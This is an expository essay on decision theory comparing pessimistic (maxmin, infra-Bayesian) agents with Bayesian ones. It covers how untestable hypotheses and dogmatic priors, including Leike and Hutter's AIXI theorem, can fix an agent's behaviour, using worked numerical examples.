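# Prior dependence of pessimistic agents on hypotheses that can never be tested

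## How a pessimistic agent uses its hypotheses

In decision theory, a pessimistic agent rates each plan by the worst result that its hypotheses about the world allow, and picks the plan whose worst result is best. Economists and statisticians have long studied this rule for situations where nobody can assign sensible probabilities to the possibilities. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel based their theory of learning agents, infra-Bayesianism, on it. The usual alternative is a Bayesian agent, which gives every hypothesis a probability and rates each plan by its average result.

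### Policies, environments and value

Both agents operate in the standard setting of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that act, observe what follows and collect rewards. Gelb (2025), in *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, explains this setting with a bird that faces three levers. At each time step the bird steps on a lever (an action), and either seeds come out or nothing happens (an observation). The actions and observations up to a given moment make up the history.

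An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward after any history and action. In the simplest environments, each lever has a fixed chance of giving seeds. In others, the chance depends on the past. For example, a lever might have a 50% chance of giving seeds if the bird used it last time, and a 100% chance otherwise.

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action after every possible history. Two examples are "always step on lever 3" and "try each lever fifty times, then stay with the one that gave a reward most often". Because a policy covers even histories that will never occur, choosing a policy means choosing a complete plan at the outset.

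A policy $\pi$ and an environment $\mu$ together fix the probability of every history. To turn that into a score, let the reward $r_t$ at each step lie between 0 and 1, and let later rewards count for less by a discount factor $\gamma$, also between 0 and 1. The value of the policy is its expected discounted reward:

$$V(\pi,\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\mu}\left[(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right]$$

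The factor $(1-\gamma)$ keeps the value between 0 and 1, so that a reward of 1 at every step gives a value of exactly 1. The discount factor measures patience. Suppose a policy earns 1 on each of the first ten steps and nothing afterwards. Its value is $1-\gamma^{10}$, which is about 0.65 when $\gamma=0.9$ but only about 0.10 when $\gamma=0.99$. A patient agent can therefore afford a long spell of experiment. (Much of the infra-Bayesian literature, Gelb included, counts losses instead of rewards. Its worst case is then a maximum, but the theory is the same.)

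### The average and the worst case

A Bayesian agent starts with a list of environments $\mu_1,\mu_2,\dots$ and a prior, which gives each of them a weight $w_i$. The weights sum to 1. The agent then follows the policy that maximises

$$\sum_i w_i\,V(\pi,\mu_i).$$

Gelb illustrates the rule with an example from the AI theorist Marcus Hutter. In one environment, a first step to the left leads to heaven, with the best reward forever, and a first step to the right leads to hell, with the worst. A second environment swaps the two. If a Bayesian agent gives weight 0.4 to the first environment and 0.6 to the second, starting left has value 0.4 and starting right has value 0.6, so it goes right. After a single observation, Bayes' rule moves all the weight to the true environment.

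Someone who knows only that a chance lies between 0.3 and 0.45 has a set of probabilities instead of a single one to average with. The philosopher Isaac Levi called such a set a credal set. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) defines it as a nonempty, closed and convex set of probability distributions. "Closed" means that the set includes its own boundary, as the interval from 0.3 to 0.45 includes its endpoints. "Convex" means that every weighted average of two distributions in the set is also in the set. A credal set assigns no weights to its members, so none is marked as more likely than another.

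With a credal set in hand, the agent can follow the maxmin rule. Write $C(\pi)$ for the set of distributions over histories that are possible when the agent follows $\pi$, and $U$ for the discounted reward of a history. The agent picks the policy that achieves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in C(\pi)}\;\mathbb{E}_{P}[U].$$

Requiring the set of distributions to be convex does not change the minimum expected reward. The expected reward under an average of two distributions is the average of their expected rewards, so it is never below the lower of the two.

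A pessimistic agent takes the minimum over distributions, not over outcomes. If it knows that a coin is fair, its credal set for the toss has one member, so it values a bet on heads at its ordinary expected value and does not assume the coin will land tails. Pessimism applies only where the agent has not committed to a single probability.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. An agent can pull one of two arms, each of which gives a reward of 1 or 0. The probability of a reward is between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2, and an unknown mechanism picks both probabilities again at every step. The worst cases are 0.3 and 0.4, so the maxmin agent pulls arm 2. A Bayesian agent needs a prior over the intervals before it can choose, and its choice depends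 on that prior. If it is certain that the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4, it pulls arm 1. With a uniform prior, the averages are 0.5 and 0.6, so it pulls arm 2.

Even if arm 1 gave rewards repeatedly, the maxmin agent would stay with arm 2. Aryal and colleagues defend this as correct, because a mechanism that picks the probabilities afresh could make arm 1 look attractive and then cut its reward. But the agent would also stay with arm 2 if the two probabilities were unknown but fixed forever, where that defence doesn't apply. A few hundred pulls of arm 1 would then reveal its true rate, and a patient agent would lose little reward by making them. The agent still doesn't experiment, because the possible probabilities include 0.3 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2. In that environment no policy has a value above 0.4, and only a policy that never pulls arm 1 reaches it. Every policy that experiments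 therefore has a worst case below 0.4, so the maxmin agent rejects it.

### Hypotheses that describe part of a world

The case for credal sets begins with a weakness in Bayesian theory. Its best guarantees assume that the agent's list of hypotheses includes the true environment and gives it some positive weight. This condition is called a grain of truth. When it holds, the agent's predictions converge on the truth, at least for events that its own policy brings about. If the list omits the true environment, the setting is called non-realizable, and the predictions may never become accurate.

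An agent can predict badly when the true pattern is not among its hypotheses. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) considers an agent that believes it is watching a coin of unknown but constant bias, with all biases equally likely at first. After $n$ flips with $h$ heads, it gives the next flip a probability of $(h+1)/(n+2)$ of landing heads. Suppose the actual sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. After fifteen flips the agent has seen five heads and ten tails, so it puts the chance of tails at 11/17, or about 0.65, but the next sixteen flips are all heads. It then puts the chance of heads at 22/33, and the next thirty-two flips are all tails. The pattern is simple, but none of the agent's hypotheses describes it, and the agent is most confident in the wrong outcome just before each long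 run.

A longer list would fix this case but not the general problem. Kosoy explained why in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. An agent has to compute with all of its hypotheses, so each of them must be simpler than the agent. The real world contains the agent, and may contain other agents at least as complex, so no complete description of it can be on the list.

The list can hold descriptions of some of the world's regularities. Kosoy's example is an infinite sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0 and the odd-numbered bits may be anything. As a credal set, this hypothesis contains every distribution that gives probability 1 to the even-numbered bits being 0. Some of those distributions produce odd-numbered bits that no computer program could generate. Infra-Bayesians call this kind of hypothesis a law, because it constrains the environment in some respects and leaves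 the rest open. Formally, a law assigns each policy a credal set of distributions over histories. An ordinary environment is the special case in which each set has one member.

Spreading a Bayesian prior over the whole credal set does not have the same effect, because averaging the distributions gives a single distribution that assigns a definite probability to each value of each odd bit. Suppose that at each step an agent may guess the next bit, for a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong, or pass for a certain reward of 0.6. On even bits, the law guarantees a reward of 1 for guessing 0. On odd bits, any fixed guess has a worst case of 0 and a guess by fair coin toss has an expected reward of 0.5, so the maxmin agent passes. Over a long run it averages 0.8 per step, whatever the odd bits are. A Bayesian whose prior gives each odd bit a 0.7 chance of being 1 guesses 1 and expects to do better.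 If the odd bits are mostly 0, it does worse until its posterior adjusts.

The problem is worse when something in the environment can predict the agent. Gelb imagines two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. A powerful predictor called Omega chooses which one to ask, and the player can decline or bet on the answer, winning $1.10 or losing $1. Bob, a Bayesian, treats Omega's choice as unrelated to his own mistakes and values the bet at five cents. But he would get both questions right only a quarter of the time. Otherwise Omega can choose one he gets wrong, so his true expectation is $0.25\times1.10-0.75\times1$, a loss of 47.5 cents. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a credal set that covers every way Omega might choose. Each bet has a negative expected value in the worst case, so she declines. As Gelb grants, Bob could also avoid the loss by giving up the assumption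 that his answer has no influence on the truth, though it would be odd for him to believe that it does.

The even-bits example is weaker evidence against Bayesian agents than it first appears. Solomonoff induction, an idealised Bayesian predictor that weighs all computable patterns by their simplicity, learns the even bits even when the odd ones follow no computable rule. This follows from a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, as Matolcsi (2023) points out in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*. Matolcsi also judged the general guarantees then available for infra-Bayesian agents to be "pretty weak", but thought it plausible that the theory brings the problem closer to a solution. The example is therefore better taken as an illustration of what a law is than as proof that laws are needed to learn such patterns.

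### Murphy

Infra-Bayesians call the minimum in the maxmin rule Murphy and picture it as an adversary who knows the agent's whole policy in advance and picks the worst possibility that the law allows. In *a very non technical introduction to infra bayesianism* (2023), Matolcsi describes Murphy as a malevolent deity bound by a law that the agent has to discover. Kosoy and Pathak turn the picture into a game. In each round, the learner picks an arm, the adversary picks any distribution that the true hypothesis allows for that arm, and the learner sees an outcome drawn from it.

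The minimum applies to value over the agent's whole life, so the worst environment may be favorable for a while if that leads the agent into a habit that does it more harm later. A good policy has to allow for this.

Murphy is a figure of speech for taking the minimum, and does not imply that the world is hostile. If the law is true of the world, the policy's expected reward is at least its worst-case value under the law, and it may be much higher if the world is not hostile.

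### Two ways of combining laws

An agent will normally have more than one law on its list, and it needs some way to combine them. Write $\Lambda_i(\pi)$ for the credal set that law $i$ assigns to policy $\pi$, and write

$$\underline{V}_i(\pi)=\min_{P\in\Lambda_i(\pi)}\mathbb{E}_P[U]$$

for the policy's worst-case value under that law. The first way to combine laws is to pool them without weights and let Murphy choose the law as well as everything the law leaves open. This is the Knightian mixture, after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished measurable risk from uncertainty that nobody can measure:

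$$V_{\text{Knight}}(\pi)=\min_i\,\underline{V}_i(\pi).$$

The alternative is to give each law a weight, as a Bayesian does with environments, and to confine Murphy to what happens within each law. This is the prior mixture:

$$V_{\text{prior}}(\pi)=\sum_i w_i\,\underline{V}_i(\pi).$$

The prior mixture is also equivalent to a single credal set. This set contains every distribution formed by taking one distribution from each $\Lambda_i(\pi)$ and averaging them with the weights $w_i$. Since the choice within one law does not restrict the choice within another, the minimum over the combined set equals the weighted sum of the separate minima. Kosoy described both forms on AXRP and presented the prior mixture as the normal way for an infra-Bayesian agent to hold its hypotheses, with a prior over laws and a worst case within each.

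The two mixtures can recommend different acts. For example, a courier must choose between a mountain pass and a valley road, and gets a reward of 1 for arriving on time and 0 otherwise. Under one law the authorities maintain the pass, and under the other they neglect it. Each law gives only a range for the chance of arriving on time.

| | Pass maintained | Pass neglected |
|---|---|---|
| Take the mountain pass | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.1 to 0.6 |
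| Take the valley road | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 |

Under the Knightian mixture, the pass is worth 0.1 and the valley road 0.4, so the courier takes the valley road. Under a prior mixture with weight 0.9 on maintenance, the pass is worth $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.1=0.73$ and the valley road is still worth 0.4, so the courier takes the pass. The prior mixture would favour the valley road only if the weight on neglect exceeded 4/7, or about 0.57.

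A prior mixture is nevertheless more cautious than an ordinary Bayesian average. If the weight on neglect rises to 0.6, the pass is worth $0.4\times0.8+0.6\times0.1=0.38$ under the prior mixture, just below the valley road. A Bayesian with the same weights who used the midpoint of each range would value the pass at 0.57 and the valley road at 0.5, and would still take the pass.

Although the agent puts no weights inside a law, it does put weights on the laws themselves, and these determine how much it will give up under one law to gain under another. An agent can also use weighted and unweighted mixtures at once. In one experiment by Aryal and colleagues, the agent had no weights between a family of safe worlds and a family of risky ones, but within each family it had an ordinary prior over the arms' chances of giving a reward.

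Infra-Bayesian agents also need to update, and for this they use an infradistribution, which is more general than a credal set. It pairs each measure (a probability distribution multiplied by a scale factor) with a constant $b$ that is added to the expected reward. When an observation rules out some histories, the expected reward from those histories moves into $b$, so the plan that looked best at the start still looks best afterwards.

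### Evidence and starting point

In the courier's case, the chance of arriving on time by the valley road is the same under both laws, so a courier who always drives through the valley learns nothing about the state of the pass. One who starts with weight 0.9 on maintenance drives over the pass and soon gets evidence about it. The starting weights determine both which road he takes first and whether he ever gets evidence that could correct them.

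A Bayesian agent's behaviour can depend very strongly on the hypotheses and weights it starts with. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, studied AIXI, an idealised Bayesian agent whose hypotheses include every computable environment. They proved that for any computable policy, some choice of weights makes AIXI follow it as long as the reward it expects from that policy does not fall too low. Maxmin and infra-Bayesian agents replace some or all of the averaging over hypotheses with a worst case, and it is not obvious whether this makes them depend less or more on their starting point. Which parts of such an agent's behaviour come from evidence, and which come from its initial hypotheses and weights?

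## What makes a hypothesis untestable

A Bayesian agent learns by moving weight towards the hypotheses that gave its observations a higher probability. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the rule for a single hypothesis: multiply its old weight by the probability it gave to the history so far, and divide by the probability that the agent's whole mixture gave to that history. The divisor is the same for every hypothesis, so it cancels in a comparison of two. For environments $\mu$ and $\nu$, a policy $\pi$ and a history $h$,

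$$\frac{w(\mu\mid h)}{w(\nu\mid h)}=\frac{w(\mu)}{w(\nu)}\cdot\frac{\Pr(h\mid\pi,\mu)}{\Pr(h\mid\pi,\nu)}.$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1 for every history that can occur under $\pi$, the relative weight of the two hypotheses never changes. A hypothesis is untestable for an agent that follows $\pi$ if this holds between it and some rival hypothesis. The definition extends to laws, since the agent cannot distinguish two laws that assign the same credal set to its policy. In both cases, the agent may be able to distinguish the two if it acts differently.

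### Two levers

Suppose an agent pulls one of two levers each day. Under the ordinary hypothesis, lever A gives a reward of 0.5 and lever B gives 0.8. Under the punishing hypothesis, lever A gives 0.5 until the agent first pulls lever B, and from that day on, both levers give 0.

If the agent pulls A every day for a thousand days, both hypotheses assign probability 1 to a reward of 0.5 each day, so the likelihood ratio is still 1. An agent that started with a probability of 0.5 for the punishing hypothesis ends with 0.5. Randomness in A's rewards would not change this. If a fair coin decided whether A gave a reward of 1 or 0, both hypotheses would assign the same probability to any particular thousand-day record, and the ratio would still be 1.

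The agent could test the two hypotheses if they made different predictions about days on which it pulls A. Suppose a warning light flashes on 1% of those days under the punishing hypothesis and never under the ordinary one. A thousand such days without a flash would give a likelihood ratio of $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004, and the agent could disregard the punishing hypothesis.

Without the light, a Bayesian agent has to decide on its prior alone. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to the punishing hypothesis. Pulling B, and staying with it if it pays, has a value of $0.8(1-p)$, while pulling A forever has a value of 0.5. The agent therefore pulls B only if

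$$0.8(1-p)>0.5,\quad\text{that is, if } p<0.375.$$

The agent learns nothing from pulling A, so waiting doesn't help. Being more patient doesn't make it more willing to try B, because the gain and the punishment both last forever and the discount factor therefore doesn't appear in the condition. If the punishment lasted only one day, the agent could go back to A afterwards. With $\gamma=0.99$, pulling B would then have a value of $0.8(1-p)+0.99\times0.5\,p$, and the agent would try it unless $p$ were above about 0.98.

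### Agreement about the policy followed

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem in 1962 that might seem to rule this out. As QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains, two observers start with different probability distributions, $P$ and $Q$, and watch the same stream of data. Suppose $P$ gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under $Q$. Then, with probability 1 under $Q$, the observers' forecasts of the whole future merge, meaning that the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event tends to zero. An agent whose prior contains a grain of truth converges as a special case, in which $Q$ is the true distribution and $P$ is the agent's mixture of hypotheses.

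The proof tracks the likelihood ratio, the ratio of the probabilities that $Q$ and $P$ give to the data. If $Q$ is true, this ratio converges to a finite, positive number. New data then hardly change it, which can happen only if $P$ and $Q$ give nearly the same probabilities to what comes next.

But the theorem requires the observers to watch the same stream, and an agent's policy determines which stream it sees. Leike therefore derives a result only about the policy the agent follows. For any such policy, and any true environment with positive prior weight, the agent's estimate of the policy's value converges to the true value. The agent need not learn the value of actions it never takes.

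In the two-lever example, the forecasts merge on the first day. Suppose the ordinary hypothesis is true and the agent starts with $p=0.5$. It pulls lever A and expects 0.5 every day, and its forecasts about its own future are always right. But it will always value lever B at 0.4, half its true value, and its regret is 0.3.

### Tests that an agent will not or cannot finish

The agent can test some hypotheses, such as the one about lever B, only by doing what it fears. If the fear is groundless, the test does no harm and even brings a reward. The agent holds back because of what would happen if the fear were justified.

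Sometimes the test is a separate act that the agent cannot undo. Suppose the two levers share wiring, and the agent can find out whether B is safe by opening the case of lever A, which permanently breaks A. If B is safe, the agent collects 0.8 a day from it. If not, the agent has no usable lever and collects nothing. The value of looking is $0.8(1-p)$, the same as the value of pulling B blindly, so the agent looks only if $p$ is below 0.375. The choice between heaven and hell has the same structure, since the first step both reveals which environment is real and settles the agent's future.

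A threat with no deadline also can't be refuted. Suppose an agent already pulls B every day and has received 0.8 each time. It considers hypotheses on which pulling B makes all rewards stop on day 1, day 2, day 3 and so on. Each uneventful day refutes one version, but every version with a later date gives the record so far the same probability as the ordinary hypothesis does. The agent can therefore test each version, but it never finishes testing the claim that rewards will stop some day.

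For a Bayesian agent, this threat fades because the weights of the versions have a finite sum, so the total weight of the versions not yet refuted shrinks toward zero. The speed depends on the prior. Suppose the family starts with a total probability of 0.5. If each version has half the weight of the one before, the family's probability after ten uneventful days is about 0.001. If the weight of the version for day $n$ is proportional to $1/(n(n+1))$, the probability after ten days is still 0.083, and it takes a thousand days to reach 0.001. The threat does not fade for an agent that invents a new version after each refutation, or that holds the versions without weights, because it always has a version dated tomorrow.

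Leike illustrates the favourable case with ravens. If all ravens are black and the agent's prior gives positive weight to the true distribution of observations, its probability that all ravens are black tends to 1, even though the agent has seen only finitely many at any time.

Without a grain of truth, an agent can fail to settle on an answer. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot, 2013) considers an agent that sees an infinite sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether the whole sequence has some property, such as eventually becoming constant. Every finite record is compatible with both answers. Belot calls a prior open-minded if, after any record, some continuation would bring the agent's probability for the property to at least one half and another would bring it below one half. Alternating between these two kinds of continuation produces a sequence on which the agent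 changes its mind forever. Belot proved that such sequences are topologically typical, meaning that all the others form a set topologists regard as negligibly small. The agent nevertheless gives probability zero to failing in this way.

### Differences that no policy can reveal

Some hypotheses cannot be told apart whatever the agent does, which statisticians call nonidentifiability. Belot gives the example of someone who hears only the results of a series of coin tosses. That person can learn whether the coin favours heads or tails, but not whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter.

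Armstrong (2018), in *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments*, defines two environments as equivalent for agents that act if, for every policy, they give the same probability to every later history after any earlier one. In one of his examples, an agent acts only once and chooses between two actions. Each action leads with equal probability to one of two outcomes, here called good and bad. In one environment, a separate coin toss settles the outcome of each action. In the other, a single hidden toss settles both in advance, so both actions would turn out well or both would turn out badly. An agent that can take only one of the actions sees a good outcome half the time in either environment. Only two agents that shared the same toss and chose different actions could notice that their outcomes always match in the second environment.

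Armstrong proved that for any finite number of turns, every environment of the type he considers has an equivalent in which only the starting state is random. An agent therefore cannot tell whether random events occur during the interaction or only at the start.

The agent also has no reason to care which of two hypotheses is true if they give every history the same probability under every policy, as long as its rewards are part of what it observes. The value $V(\pi,\mu)$ is an average over histories, so for two such hypotheses $\mu$ and $\nu$, $V(\pi,\mu)=V(\pi,\nu)$ for every $\pi$. A Bayesian agent can treat the two as one hypothesis with the combined weight, because $w_1V+w_2V=(w_1+w_2)V$. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes this step for "universes", which are hypotheses that cover the agent's own actions as well as its observations. The weight of each environment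 is the sum of the prior weights of all the universes that induce it. For a maxmin agent, adding a second copy of a hypothesis does not change the minimum.

In infra-Bayesianism, two descriptions of the world are by definition the same law if they yield the same credal set for every policy. The theory also adds to each set every further member that would never lower a worst-case value, so two sets that always give the same worst-case values become identical. The threat from lever B remains, because the ordinary and punishing hypotheses are still two laws. They agree about the policy of always pulling A but disagree about every policy that pulls B.

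Inseparable hypotheses matter to an agent that values something it cannot observe. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) study agents whose rewards always exist but may be hidden, for instance because the human supervisor who reports them has gone home. In their example, going right leads to a snake, going up leads to gold bars, and going left leads to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold. The agent can never see which one it gets by going left. Their pessimistic agent assumes the lowest possible reward for whatever it can never observe, so it settles on the gold even if the chest is there.

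If the snake is worth 0, the gold 0.7 and the chest 1, a Bayesian agent goes left when it gives the chest a probability above 0.7. That probability never changes, however often the agent goes left. The prior therefore determines the agent's choice, even with no threat of punishment and no irreversible act.

*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) sorts such problems by how much the hidden rewards matter. A problem is solvable if some policy is best under all the reward functions that the agent cannot tell apart, and unsolvable otherwise. It is hopeless if every policy is best under at least one of those reward functions, as when the agent never sees any reward. The snake problem is unsolvable but not hopeless, because going right is not best under any of them.

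### Untested, unpredictable and improbable hypotheses

An agent that has never seen the result of going left may not know whether the result is hidden forever or just hard to observe. An optimistic agent would keep trying to observe a reward it can never see, while an agent that assumed the worst from the start would give up on rewards it could have observed with more effort. Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm avoids both problems by making the agent try hard enough to observe whatever is observable and assume the worst only about what remains. In their experiments, the algorithm reached the best policy when the problem was solvable and the best worst-case policy when it was not.

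A hypothesis is merely untested if the agent's policy will eventually test it, and the resulting data can then quickly settle a large disagreement. In a simulation by QuantEcon, one observer initially gives heads a probability of 0.11 and another gives it 0.89. After 600 tosses of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, their forecasts are about 0.64 and 0.65. Without any tosses, their forecasts would not have changed.

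A hypothesis can be testable even if it makes outcomes unpredictable. Suppose a law lets Murphy choose a coin's bias afresh at each toss, with the chance of heads always between 0.3 and 0.7. Past tosses never narrow that range for the next one, so the agent's forecasts don't improve. But whatever Murphy does, the probability of twenty heads in a row is at most $0.7^{20}$, or about 0.0008, so such a run would be strong evidence against the law and in favour of a rival that allows higher chances. By contrast, the punishing hypothesis about lever B is deterministic, but a thousand days with lever A do not test it.

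A low probability does not make a hypothesis untestable. The weight an agent gives a hypothesis affects the evidence it can get only by influencing its policy. If the ordinary hypothesis is true, an agent that starts with $p=0.37$ pulls lever B on the first day, refutes the punishing hypothesis and earns 0.8 a day from then on. An agent that starts with $p=0.38$ never pulls B, so it earns 0.5 a day forever and its $p$ stays at 0.38. Pulling B would have corrected the second agent just as well, since only a prior of exactly zero or one is beyond correction by any observation. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior likewise gives every hypothesis some weight, but gives a punishing one enough to keep the agent from ever testing it.

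## How a dogmatic prior fixes a Bayesian agent's behaviour

The agent that never pulls lever B has only two hypotheses, so a single bad weight decides what it does. Leike and Hutter used the dogmatic prior in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* to show that adding hypotheses need not help, even when the agent gives some weight to every computable environment and so has many other possibilities to set against any one fear.

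### AIXI and its universal machine

AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is the Bayesian agent with this very long list of environments, and its usual prior favours simple ones. An environment $\mu$ whose shortest program has $K(\mu)$ bits gets a weight of $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. The weighted average of these environments is a universal mixture $\xi$, and AIXI follows the policy with the highest value in $\xi$. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so it serves as a theoretical ideal.

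The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In the theory, a universal Turing machine serves as the language, and it can run any program given a suitable encoding. There are infinitely many such machines, and each yields its own weights.

For pure prediction, the choice of machine hardly matters. Solomonoff induction, the predictor on which Hutter based AIXI, makes at most $K(x)$ errors on a computable binary sequence $x$, where $K(x)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for $x$. Suppose that program has 500 bits on one machine, and a second machine can run the first machine's programs after reading a 100-bit translator. The shortest program on the second machine then has at most 600 bits, so the error bound rises from 500 to at most 600 over an infinite sequence. Results of this kind are called invariance theorems.

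Perhaps for this reason, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI as "essentially uniquely defined", in contrast to Bayesian statistics, which does not specify the prior. But the argument from prediction does not apply to action, because AIXI sees only the results of the actions it takes.

### The theorem

Write $V(\pi,\xi\mid h)$ for the value that policy $\pi$ has in the mixture $\xi$ from history $h$ onwards, again on a scale from 0 to 1. A history is consistent with $\pi$ if every action in it is the one $\pi$ prescribes. Leike and Hutter proved the following:

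*Let $\pi$ be any computable policy, $\xi$ any universal mixture and $\varepsilon$ any positive number. Then there is a universal mixture $\xi'$ such that, after every history $h$ that is consistent with $\pi$ and has $V(\pi,\xi\mid h)>\varepsilon$, the action $\pi(h)$ is the only optimal action under $\xi'$.*

The new mixture depends on $\pi$ and $\varepsilon$ but not on the true environment. Someone could therefore pick a policy, build the prior and put the agent in any computable environment. The agent would follow the policy as long as the policy's value under $\xi$ stayed above $\varepsilon$.

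The proof needs only one unusual environment, $\nu$. It produces observations and rewards exactly as $\xi$ does until the agent first departs from $\pi$, and from that step on it pays 0 forever. This is the punishing hypothesis about lever B on a grand scale. It is on AIXI's list because $\pi$ is computable, so a program can check each action against it. The new mixture is

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi .$$

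Every environment keeps at least $\varepsilon/2$ times its old weight, so $\xi'$ is still universal. (The weights add up to less than 1, which the theory allows, since only their ratios affect the choice.)

Now let the agent follow $\pi$. Because $\nu$ and $\xi$ give every history along the way the same probability, the likelihood ratio stays at 1. The posterior weight of $\nu$ is

$$\frac{\tfrac12\,\xi(h)}{\tfrac12\,\xi(h)+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi(h)}=\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}$$

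after every such history $h$, where $\xi(h)$ is the probability of the observations and rewards in $h$, given the actions. The rest, $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, stays on $\xi$.

The agent then compares two options. If it keeps to $\pi$, both parts of the mixture give the same value:

$$V(\pi,\xi'\mid h)=V(\pi,\xi\mid h)>\varepsilon .$$

If it takes any other action, $\nu$ contributes nothing and $\xi$ contributes at most 1, so the value is at most

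$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 0+\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 1=\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}<\varepsilon .$$

Keeping to $\pi$ is therefore strictly better.

With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the initial weights are 0.5 on $\nu$ and 0.05 on $\xi$. The posterior weights are about 0.909 and 0.091, and they stay there as long as the agent follows $\pi$. For example, $\pi$ might be "always pull lever A", where A gives a reward of 0.3 a day and B would give 1. The agent soon learns A's reward, but it values any departure from $\pi$ at 0.091 or less, so it keeps pulling A and forgoes 0.7 a day forever.

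The weight on $\nu$ is this large only because the theorem has to cover every policy worth more than $\varepsilon$. A weight above $1-v$ is enough to hold an agent to a policy of value $v$, since departing is then worth less than $v$ even if the alternative yields 1. The required weight therefore falls as the policy's value rises, from just over 0.7 for a policy worth 0.3 to just over 0.01 for a policy worth 0.99.

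### When the agent departs

The theorem guarantees that the agent follows $\pi$ when $\pi$ is worth more than $\varepsilon$. Below that value, the agent may depart from $\pi$ but does not have to. For example, if $\varepsilon=0.1$ and the best alternative is worth 0.8 according to $\xi$, the agent values a departure at $0.8/11$, or about 0.073. It therefore still follows $\pi$ when $\pi$ is worth 0.09, and may depart only when $\pi$ is worth less than about 0.073.

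Suppose lever A wears out and its reward falls towards 0. Eventually the agent would give up almost no reward by trying B, so it pulls B. If B gives any reward, $\nu$ is refuted, all the weight returns to $\xi$, and the agent continues as if its prior had been $\xi$ from the start. If B gives 0 on the first day, the agent may become more convinced of $\nu$, which predicted that result.

A dogmatic prior can keep the agent following a mediocre policy forever, though the agent may abandon a policy that fails completely. In one example from Leike and Hutter, the agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy $\pi$ predicts one bit in three correctly. AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior then gets an average reward of 1/3 per step, less than the 1/2 it would get by tossing a coin. In a problem with several levers, such a prior can keep the agent pulling any one lever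 whose expected reward is above zero.

The prediction example depends on the agent caring about later rewards, because AIXI succeeds at sequence prediction if it values only the next one. Once such an agent has learned the pattern, it knows when $\pi$ is about to guess wrongly. At that moment following $\pi$ is worth almost nothing to it, so the escape condition is met. It guesses the other bit, receives a reward of 1 and refutes $\nu$. An agent that looks further ahead also counts the correct guesses still to come, so it does not risk deviating from $\pi$.

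Two corollaries remove most of the freedom that the escape condition leaves the agent. According to one, for any computable policy $\pi$ and any $\varepsilon>0$, there is a universal mixture for which AIXI's value is within $\varepsilon$ of $\pi$'s in every environment, computable or not. The proof uses the discount factor. With $\gamma=0.99$, everything after the first 459 steps contributes less than 0.01 to the value. There are finitely many possible histories of that length, and $\pi$ has a positive value in $\xi$ after each of them because $\xi$ always leaves some chance of future reward, so the threshold can be set below the smallest of these values. The agent then follows $\pi$ for all 459 steps, and its later actions change the value by less than 0.01.

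Leike and Hutter's other corollary concerns an agent with a finite lifetime, which gives no weight to anything after some step $m$. For any policy, some universal mixture makes that policy's actions the only optimal ones until the agent's lifetime ends.

### Intelligence scores and Pareto optimality

These results also undermine the standard reasons for calling AIXI optimal. Shane Legg and Hutter had proposed to measure a policy's intelligence by its average value over all computable environments, weighted by simplicity:

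$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi)=\sum_i w_i\,V(\pi,\mu_i)=V(\pi,\xi).$$

AIXI maximises $V(\pi,\xi)$ by definition, so it gets the top score whenever the agent and the test use the same weights. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still presents AIXI as the upper bound of this measure, which is true when the weights match.

Changing the weights in the agent's prior or in the test can change scores almost arbitrarily. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI imitate any computable policy, including one of the worst, so its score on the original test can be as close to the minimum as one likes. Changing the test can also make the same agent score badly. For any deterministic AIXI, there is an environment in which its first action leads to reward 0 forever and every other first action leads to reward 1 forever. If the test gives this environment a weight of 0.99, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and any policy that starts with a different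 action scores at least 0.99. Similarly, some universal mixture gives "do nothing" a nearly maximal score.

Another claim for AIXI was that it is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal when the class contains all computable environments, so the criterion does not rule out any policy. Suppose policy $\sigma$ dominates policy $\pi$. The two must act differently after some history. The class contains an environment that reproduces that history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent acts as $\pi$ does and 0 forever otherwise. In that environment $\pi$ does better than $\sigma$, so $\sigma$ cannot dominate $\pi$.

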